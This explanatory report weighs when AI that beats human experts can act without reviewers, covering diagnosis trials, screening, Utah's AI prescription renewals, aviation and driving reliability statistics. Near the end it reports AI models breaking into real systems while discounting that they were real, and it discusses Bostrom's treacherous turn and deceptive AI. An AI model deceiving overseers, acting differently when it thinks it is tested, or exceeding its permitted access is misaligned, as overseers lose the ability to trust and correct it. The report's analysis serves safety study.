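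Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that this set contained 304 cases and that physicians without references got 22% of them right. On more typical emergency cases, Microsoft AI's paper reports 80% accuracy for the system and 47% for the physicians.

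The 22% shows how much the test conditions matter. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that the doctors in the 2025 version, who scored about 20%, had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Giving doctors references in the new study closed nearly a quarter of the gap, and colleagues might close more. 박 cites an objection from TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams normally handle cases this hard, not the general physicians Microsoft tested. The result is strong evidence that the AI beats a general physician working alone on these cases, but the review a hospital would be giving up is normally done by specialists or teams.

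### What a simulated case leaves out

A published case is tidier than what happened, because somebody has already chosen which symptoms and test results to record and left out much of what turned out to be irrelevant. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or look much sicker than a doctor would expect from the test results, and the AI in a simulation can't examine anyone.

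The hard cases are also a poor test of false alarms, because almost every patient in them has something unusual. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people with a certain complaint has a rare disease, and an AI recognises it in 83% of people who have it but wrongly diagnoses it in 2% of the others. Among 100,000 people, it would find 83 cases and give about 2,000 others a false diagnosis, some of whom would have unnecessary biopsies or drugs. Researchers can measure the 83% with a collection of difficult cases, but not the 2%. Microsoft's emergency cases partly address this because they involve more common conditions, but the patients had been ill enough to be admitted to hospital.

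Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whether it delays treatment for a rash or for a heart attack. In NOHARM, a 2025 benchmark built from 100 real requests for specialist advice, researchers scored 31 language models on the harm their recommendations could do. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), the worst model's recommendations could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and safety scores correlated only moderately with scores on ordinary medical tests. Newer models may be safer, but a high diagnostic score alone would not prove it.

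EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. 박 reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned.

Researchers from the same hospital and Harvard had already tried an older OpenAI model, o1, on real emergency records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient for whom the model correctly suggested that lupus, an autoimmune disease, had inflamed the heart. Using the information available when patients first arrived, the model gave the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for a doctor. The difference is nine patients, so the evidence is weaker than the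 percentages suggest. The model received only text, and its answers did not affect anyone's care.

### Does adding a doctor improve the result?

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises three studies that scored doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone. Goh and colleagues ran two of them, on diagnosis in 2024 and on choosing treatment in 2025. In the third, McDuff and colleagues (2025) counted how often the correct diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions.

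| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis (50 doctors) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, treatment (92 doctors) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, diagnosis (20 doctors) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

AI help raised the doctors' scores in every study, but the doctors with AI never beat the AI alone. In the two studies of diagnosis, they scored 16 and 7 points lower than the AI alone. The 2026 studies in the same summary compared doctors against AI but did not combine them, so they can't show what effect a human reviewer would have. In one of them, AI chose an appropriate treatment plan in 95% of first visits and doctors in 72%. The visits took place over an unfamiliar text chat, with actors playing the patients.

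A simple calculation shows why review can make a good system worse. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects, and r the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly changes. Review raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × r.

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor corrects half its mistakes, review helps as long as the doctor wrongly overrules fewer than 5.6% of its correct answers. At 99% accuracy, that limit falls to about 0.5%, so doctors have to be more selective about overruling a more accurate AI.

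Doctors don't reliably correct AI's mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave AI advice on six cases to 44 doctors who had all been trained to use AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received no wrong advice.

None of these trials directly tested human review. The doctors used AI as an adviser while working on written cases, whereas a reviewer in a hospital would examine the AI's decision and could ask the patient another question. The studies also mostly measure average scores. Suppose that in 10,000 cases, a reviewer corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 100. Accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but review is still worthwhile if 5 of the 50 would have killed someone and the 100 new ones only delay treatment. A hospital therefore needs to know which mistakes the AI makes, as well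 as how many.

### Where AI already decides with less review

Health services have reduced human review mostly in repetitive work, not in the hard diagnoses on which AI has done best against doctors.

| Use | What the AI decides | What still goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Eye screening in diabetes | Whether to refer the patient or repeat the test in a year | Everyone it refers, and anyone whose photographs it can't read |
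| Normal chest X-rays | That a clearly normal image needs no radiologist | Every other image |
| Breast screening in the MASAI trial | Whether one radiologist or two should read the mammogram | Every mammogram, and every decision to call a woman back |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | Whether to renew certain existing prescriptions | New prescriptions, excluded drugs and cases it passes on |

None of these decisions has to be made within seconds. The main pressure is that doctors have too little time, which affects routine work most because there is so much of it.

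### Eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices any loss of sight. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. A worker in an ordinary clinic photographs the eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

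The trial behind that decision tested the system on 900 patients at ten clinics. The system detected 87% of the people who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. About 24% of the patients had more than mild disease. At those rates, for every 1,000 people screened, the software would refer 209 who have it and 71 who don't, and would wrongly advise 31 to come back in a year.

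Those 31 errors may do less harm than one might expect, because the disease usually progresses slowly and the next test may catch it. Without the AI test, patients often get no test at all. In a trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed an eye examination, but only 22% of those referred to a specialist did. An AI less accurate than the best specialists could still save more people's sight if it tests many more people.

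Manufacturers must report serious harm they learn about to the regulator, but a missed case is usually discovered only if a later examination finds the disease and somebody connects it to the earlier result. The maker of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, accepts legal responsibility for its errors, which gives it a reason to look for them. At least two competing systems have since gained US authorisation. Use spread slowly after authorisation, and by mid-2023 one large US insurance database contained only about 15,000 claims for this kind of test.

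### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which writes final reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence. Doubtful cases go to a radiologist. The kidney system of Pollack and colleagues likewise settles a case only when its confidence is high enough.

Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals in 2023. It identified 99.1% of the abnormal images, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports, though radiologists may leave minor or long-standing changes out of a report. For critical abnormalities, the AI reached 99.8%. It achieved this by being cautious, so it cleared only 28% of the normal images. Because most of the images in this group were abnormal, that would have removed less than a tenth of the radiologists' work.

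Oxipit introduces the system to a hospital in stages. It runs first on old images, then alongside radiologists who check its reports, and finally on its own. During the first two stages, the hospital can count mistakes directly. Once radiologists stop seeing the images the AI has cleared, the hospital can find mistakes only by re-reading a sample or waiting for a patient to return with a disease that was visible on the earlier X-ray.

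European certification permits this kind of use but doesn't require hospitals to adopt it. In the United States, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the regulator in 2020 that it was too early to let AI read images on its own, and called for more rigorous testing and monitoring.

### Breast screening and the MASAI trial

Two radiologists read every mammogram in many European screening programmes. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to one in which AI first scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. AI replaced the second radiologist for images with scores up to 9, which were most of them, and two radiologists still read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked.

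The AI procedure needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists using it detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 under the standard procedure, and false positives hardly changed.

The researchers followed the women for two years to find cancers that screening had missed, counting interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI may have reduced missed cancers by as much as 35% or increased them by as much as 18%. Both figures are within the limit of a 20% increase that the trial's designers had set in advance.

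The researchers also reported that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. They calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers, which with AI gives 338/(338 + 82). Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4% because radiologists found more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. The rise in sensitivity is therefore weaker evidence than the number of interval cancers, and by that measure AI with fewer readings did at least roughly as well as two radiologists. The trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer.

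Researchers tracked errors better in the MASAI trial than in any of the other three uses because they followed the women whose mammograms looked normal. A screening programme can keep doing this by linking its records to a cancer registry, although the results take two years. Other countries want their own evidence, and in February 2025 the British government announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women, in which hospitals would test several AI systems before any national decision.

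### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Utah was the first US state to allow this without a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs that a doctor has already prescribed for a long-term condition. It excludes controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The AI asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

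Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could act alone. That many reviews are enough to reveal a common mistake, but not a drug interaction that affects one patient in several thousand. The company also took out malpractice insurance for the AI, so an injured patient has somebody to sue. But a renewal that should have been refused can be difficult to recognise. If a patient's kidneys slowly get worse on a drug that a doctor would have stopped, the patient and their doctors may not connect the damage to the renewal.

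State and federal law technically do not let AI handle prescriptions, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. By July Utah's medical board wanted the state's pilot halted, but the state expanded the programme. By October it included pilots from Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

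The board and the state officials were weighing different harms. An unnecessary delay in renewing a blood-pressure drug can harm a patient who runs out, and that happens every day. A careless renewal may be rarer but worse. The threshold rule could settle the question if both rates were known. To measure them, the state would have to follow patients after renewal and compare them with patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

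### Where doctors and lawmakers refused

Sedation during a colonoscopy can go wrong within minutes, so it may be a better candidate for automation than prescribing. Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine gave the sedative propofol and automatically reduced or stopped it if the patient's breathing or oxygen level fell. The Food and Drug Administration rejected the machine in 2010 but approved it in 2013 for healthy adults, on condition that an anaesthesia professional be immediately available. Anaesthetists had opposed it on safety grounds, though it also threatened part of their income. Few hospitals bought it, and the company stopped selling it in 2016.

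Sedasys, an automated sedation system, is evidence that control does not pass to a machine just because there is little time to react. An anaesthetist is already in the room and can respond quickly, while a defibrillator has to work when nobody else is there. Sedasys also required a professional close by, which removed much of the saving that would have justified buying it.

Some lawmakers ruled out automatic decisions before the technology was widely used. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed clinician make any decision to deny, delay or change care on medical grounds. An insurer may still let software approve a treatment without review. A mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money, but the patient's health can suffer if care is wrongly denied.

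## How much trouble-free use it takes to rule out a rare failure

Imagine that doctors make a harmful mistake in 10 of every 1,000 cases, and an AI does so in 2. A trial of 5,000 cases would almost certainly show that the AI is better. But the AI also has a fault that kills one patient in 100,000. The trial has only about a 5% chance of including even one such death, and the fault raises the AI's average only from 2 mistakes per 1,000 cases to 2.01. If the AI then handles 10 million cases a year, the fault kills about 100 of those patients.

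The average in this example is accurate, and the AI may still be the better choice. But the trial probably won't reveal the fault, and if doctors never fail in that way, records of their mistakes won't reveal it either.

### The rule of three

A short calculation shows how much a clean record proves. Let a system fail at a constant rate of λ per hour, with independent hours, so that a failure in one hour does not make a failure in another more likely. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). The upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would happen only 5% of the time:

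e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. The rule works equally well for miles, flights or patients. The chance that the true rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what else people know about the system.

| Evidence | Upper bound if nothing went wrong | Target | Clean record needed |
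|---|---|---|---|
| 61.3 hours of test flights with the civil ground-avoidance software | 0.05 dangerous errors per hour | 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours |
| 1,670 automatic pull-ups in the F-16 test programme | 1 failure in about 560 | 1 in 1,000, the proposed civil limit | 3,000 pull-ups |
| 250 prescription renewals that doctors check in Utah | 1 error in about 83 | 1 in 5,000, for a rare drug interaction | 15,000 renewals |

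A record with one failure still bounds the failure rate, but the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Over more than a decade, Airbus's A330 and A340 flew 28 million hours and had one dive like the Qantas one, so the upper bound is about one dive per 6 million hours.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one per billion flight hours. Such a strict target is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure.

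In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for very rare failures. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, it fails about once in 10 billion hours. Seeing a single failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

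Testing still takes too long if engineers measure how quickly a program improves as they fix its bugs and then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The most frequent bugs appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

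A developer's good reputation gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a company has built ten products and all ten met their safety target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing the same, which leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short. The formula assumes that the products are comparable and that nothing else is known.

Regulators have partly accepted this. The avionics guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could confirm with enough confidence that software met one. It relies on good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing.

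The target is easier for cars, because human drivers kill people far more often than aircraft systems are allowed to. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety against the American figures for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported crashes |
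|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars never fail | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 65 million |

The last row allows a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. A modern company could do it in about ten years with 5,000 cars, but it would probably change the software many times in those years. The human death rate used as the benchmark changes too. For American drivers, it had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

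Human drivers never passed a test like this either, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so even rare human failures have happened often enough to appear in the records.

### What can replace the missing hours

Simulators can cover distances that no fleet could. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues noted in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Engineers can save more time by simulating only dangerous situations. If one mile in 10,000 contains a situation in which a car might kill someone, then 27,500 such situations without a death provide as much evidence as 275 million ordinary miles. But this works only if the one-in-10,000 figure is right and nobody dies in the miles left out. A kind of failure that nobody foresaw could easily occur in those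 miles, because nobody had a reason to class them as dangerous.

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input at once. Johnson and Butler caution in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Boeing specified that MCAS should act on a single sensor, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented either crash.

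Zhao and colleagues used a method called conservative Bayesian inference to include evidence from outside the road tests. Engineers can rarely justify a complete set of probabilities for how safe a car is, but they may be able to defend one statement, such as being 90% confident that it is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method uses the worst case consistent with that statement, which is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each trouble-free mile improves the odds slightly, and 69 million are enough, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

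Engineers who start with 10% confidence need 476 million trouble-free miles. They therefore have to justify starting at 90%, perhaps with a simple backup system that they have checked thoroughly. After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, while the standard calculation requires 243 million.

A log may record a failure without showing whether the software intervened needlessly or failed to intervene. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

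Engineers can also demand less of the complicated part. Under British nuclear guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs greater reliability must have separate protection. The Simplex architecture, which Hobbs and colleagues describe, applies a similar idea to a complex controller that nobody has fully verified. A monitor hands control to a backup when the system is about to breach a safety limit. Hobbs and Li treat Auto GCAS as an example, with the pilot as the unpredictable controller, a role an AI could also fill.

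In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that the arrangement can be safe even if nobody has verified the backup in advance, provided the system checks its commands as it runs. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

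Engineers can test the AI and the monitor separately. If the AI gets an aircraft into danger once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor fails to rescue it one time in 1,000, an accident happens once in 10 million hours. Engineers could support the two figures with 30,000 flight hours in which the AI causes no danger and 3,000 successful rescues, instead of 30 million flight hours without an accident. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the AI and the monitor fail independently, and a bad sensor that both rely on would make them fail together. The monitor also needs a limit that a simple program can check, such as height above the ground. No simple program can tell whether a diagnosis is right, so this solution is much less useful in medicine than in aviation.

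### When the test does not resemble the job

A bridge that holds 40 tonnes in a test will also hold 20, but software that passes a demanding test can still fail under ordinary conditions if it receives a particular combination of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers have no general measure of how demanding a new environment will be. NASA's ground-avoidance software, for example, would have taken control needlessly far more often in ordinary flying than its test flights had suggested.

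Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more clean miles a car needs when it moves to another city. The car in their earlier example has driven its 69 million clean miles in one city. If its makers are 99% sure that the new city is no more dangerous, they need about 19 million more clean miles there. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million, far more than they needed in the first city. The same figures apply to a software update if the makers are equally sure that it is no worse than the old version.

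### Identical copies can fail together

The rule of three assumes independent hours, but a million cars running the same software do not provide a million independent tests. Compare two fleets of a million cars that each kill 100 people a year on average:

| | Separate failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of death | Each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person | Each year has a 1% chance of a faulty update that kills 10,000 people |
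| Deaths in a typical year | 80 to 120 | 0 |
| Chance of ten years without a death | Practically none | 90% |

After ten years, the fleet with the shared failure has gone 10 million car-years without a death. Applying the rule of three to that total would give a bound of 3 deaths per 10 million car-years, which is more than 300 times too low. All the cars share the same risk each year, so the evidence amounts to ten observations, which can rule out only a yearly chance of disaster above about 30%.

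Separate failures also give a warning. Engineers can investigate the first few deaths and correct the fault before it kills many more people, while the shared failure may kill 10,000 before anyone knows it exists. The A320 recall was closer to the first case, because one dive that caused minor injuries revealed a weakness in around 6,000 aircraft.

People usually vary more than copies of a program do. MCAS behaved the same way on both Lion Air flights, but the two crews handled the same fault differently. But people sometimes fail together as well. Doctors' shared habit of setting defibrillators to act quickly may have killed patients.

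A natural remedy is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This makes failures much rarer if the versions fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, if each of three versions fails once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than it predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so several teams are likely to mishandle the same ones.

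Voting can still help, but testing cannot show that the versions are independent enough. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure. Engineers who took the lack of joint failures as proof of independence would think the system more than 300 times safer than it is.

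### When people no longer do the job

Judging whether a machine does better than people requires knowing how people would have done. The braking studies are already running short of new cars without the system for comparison. Single interventions are also hard to judge, because a safe stop doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad explain that investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise from data recorded before the intervention, and the answer depends on the model they use. Without that work, a needless intervention that hurts nobody can be mistaken for one that prevented an accident.

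Random assignment can show whether an automatic system's interventions are needed, as it did when MADIT-RIT found that many defibrillator treatments were unnecessary. A health service that uses AI could leave a random 1% of its cases to doctors. With 10 million cases a year, it would have 100,000 for comparison, enough to track average outcomes. But if the AI really is better, the patients in that 1% get worse care, and the service may find that hard to defend after a few years.

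Using an automatic system may also change how well people perform without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in about 22% of the patients they examined without AI. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other things may also have changed, but loss of practice is a plausible explanation.

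When people lose skill, the machine looks better by comparison. If people make 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases and the machine makes 8, the risk ratio is 0.8. If people get worse and make 12, the ratio falls to 0.67, although the machine still makes 8. Reviewers who have lost practice will also catch fewer of the machine's mistakes, which weakens the case for keeping them. And if a hospital has to switch the machine off because of a serious fault, the doctors who take over will be less capable than the ones it replaced.

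### What changes when the system has learned its behaviour

Engineers can read the conditions under which Auto GCAS pulls up. After the Qantas dives, investigators found a flaw that every earlier review had missed, and Airbus corrected it. But a learned model gets its behaviour from training examples, and nobody can read it to find out what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

According to Zhao and colleagues, machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining confidence in a system, so evidence from operation becomes more important. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that data from earlier versions of a learned component probably cannot support a claim about the current one, because nobody can explain how the versions differ. With fixed rules, engineers can at least compare the old and new code. A company that retrains its model every few months may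 therefore never collect 300,000 trouble-free hours on any one version.

A language model's answers vary by chance, so the same request can produce a safe answer many times and then a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while users send billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million answers would probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but would happen about 1,000 times in every billion.

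Their solution uses near misses, which a simple count of failures ignores. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model will give the dangerous answer, even if it has not yet done so. They take the ten requests with the highest probabilities. On the scale −log(−log p), the highest probabilities rise roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of requests grows, so they extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

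That is much more than the rule of three could show from 900 clean answers. But the forecasts of the worst request were too low about a third of the time, and the method assumes that users' requests resemble the test requests. Researchers also have to define the dangerous behaviour before they can estimate its probability, so the method cannot discover new kinds of failure.

Developers face a further difficulty if a model behaves differently when it treats its situation as a test. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described security exercises in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found that the models tended to discount evidence that the systems were real. It had not anticipated this in its pre-release checks, and it said that how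 to build tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

Anthropic then ran newer models through a simulation of one incident. They took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because this was true, the company was cautious about what the result implied for real systems.

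## Would AI that outperforms people lose its human reviewers?

When tests can't rule out a rare and deadly fault in an AI, people may want to check each of its decisions. But even an AI with such a fault may make fewer mistakes than the person checking it, in which case the checking can itself cause deaths. Researchers disagree about whether high stakes would keep human reviewers in place or lead to their removal, but several on both sides doubt that people will go on approving every decision an AI makes.

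### The argument that high stakes slow delegation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish AI's capabilities from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect capabilities to keep growing, perhaps indefinitely, but think people can still choose how much power to give AI.

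Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to hand over control slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round on real roads had to be safe enough to justify a larger one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove reliable in less critical work before an organisation trusts it with anything consequential, and that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise, which expanded more aggressively, lost its licence. Their analysis excludes military AI, so automatic air defence isn't a counterexample.

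They write that if a person must approve every action, as human review usually requires, most of the benefit of automation disappears, so the review either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect people to keep control by other means, such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. For the few tasks that need superhuman speed, such as parts of nuclear reactor control, they favour narrow automatic tools inside a system that people run, a description that also fits Auto GCAS.

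In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are impatient with some forms of human control. They criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". They still expect organisations to change more slowly than the technology.

Critics have mainly attacked the safety half of the argument. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the 2025 essay is popular partly because people would like it to be true. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* replies to another critic, Thompson, that slow adoption was an argument about jobs, while the argument about misuse relies on spreading defences across society. Slow adoption does little to protect human reviewers, since a hospital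 could take ten years to buy a diagnostic AI and then drop the human check a month later.

### The argument that high stakes speed it up

The opposing argument treats automatic brakes and defibrillators as precedents. It holds that once a machine has been shown to save lives, keeping a person in charge means accepting deaths the machine would have prevented, which looks more reckless as those deaths increase. Slotkin (2026) makes this case for self-driving cars in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. He says the cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year, and blames their slow adoption on drivers' illusion that they are better than average.

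In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation used a model to compare introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Introducing them early saved more lives in most scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. If American roads kill 40,000 people a year and such cars do half the driving, even the 10% improvement saves about 2,000 lives a year.

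In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the legal scholars Froomkin and Kerr and the computer scientist Pineau made a similar prediction about medicine. They expected malpractice law to require machine diagnosis once it was demonstrably better than diagnosis by doctors, and then to create strong pressure to leave the doctor out. They thought this was dangerous because doctors would eventually be unable to audit the machines, and they proposed changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

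*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how human reviewers could disappear even without evidence that removing them saves lives. A firm that requires strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and may go out of business. AI work may also become too fast, extensive and complicated for people to follow. And once people expect a job to be automated, they stop training for it, so the experienced reviewers a firm would want in 15 years never start their careers.

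Kulveit and colleagues go much further, concluding that humanity could permanently lose its influence over economies, culture and governments. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Accidents can interrupt that progress, as when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX and made Boeing weaken MCAS.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer more generally that companies in industries from steamboats to meatpacking have long competed by cutting safety standards, and that this stops when regulators make them pay for the harm they cause. But they acknowledge that this works much better in transport, where people can usually trace a crash to its cause, than in social media, where researchers still disagree about what the harms are. Much of medicine is closer to social media in this respect, because a patient may not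 learn for years, if ever, that an AI missed an early tumour.

### When a good record earns too much trust

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which AI gradually comes to run trains, cars, household robots and weapons. Investigators trace occasional fatal accidents to the AI's poor judgement. Smarter systems have fewer accidents, so engineers conclude that smarter AI is safer, and for years the evidence supports them. They then test a far more capable system in a closed environment, find it cooperative and release it. But it had cooperated only because it was too weak to do otherwise, and Bostrom called its later change of behaviour the "treacherous turn".

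The engineers in this story have accurate records, but they wrongly assume that good behaviour will continue to have the same cause. Suppose they initially give a system a 70% chance of being reliable, a 20% chance of being clumsy and a 10% chance of behaving well for strategic reasons. It then builds a clean record that a clumsy system would manage only 1% of the time. The chance that it is clumsy falls to about 0.25%, but the chance that it is strategic rises to about 12.5%, because a strategic system would have the same clean record as a reliable one.

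The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies is hard to maintain. The Alignment Forum article *Treacherous Turn* says some people call his alternative a "sordid stumble". If he is right, most deceptive systems would give themselves away early. In the example, if nine out of ten did so during the trial period, a clean record would cut the chance that a system is strategic from 10% to 1.4%.

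Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and they don't have to rely on the model alone for safety. How reassuring this is depends on how well those methods work, which a record of safe use alone can't establish.

Even without deception, a rare fault may stay hidden until the reviewers have left.

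### Do reviewers improve the result?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Where the AI was the better of the two, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Where the person was better, adding the AI raised it by 0.46. Two of the experiments show the difference:

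| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The bird experts could tell when it was wrong, while people who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for overruling the AI.

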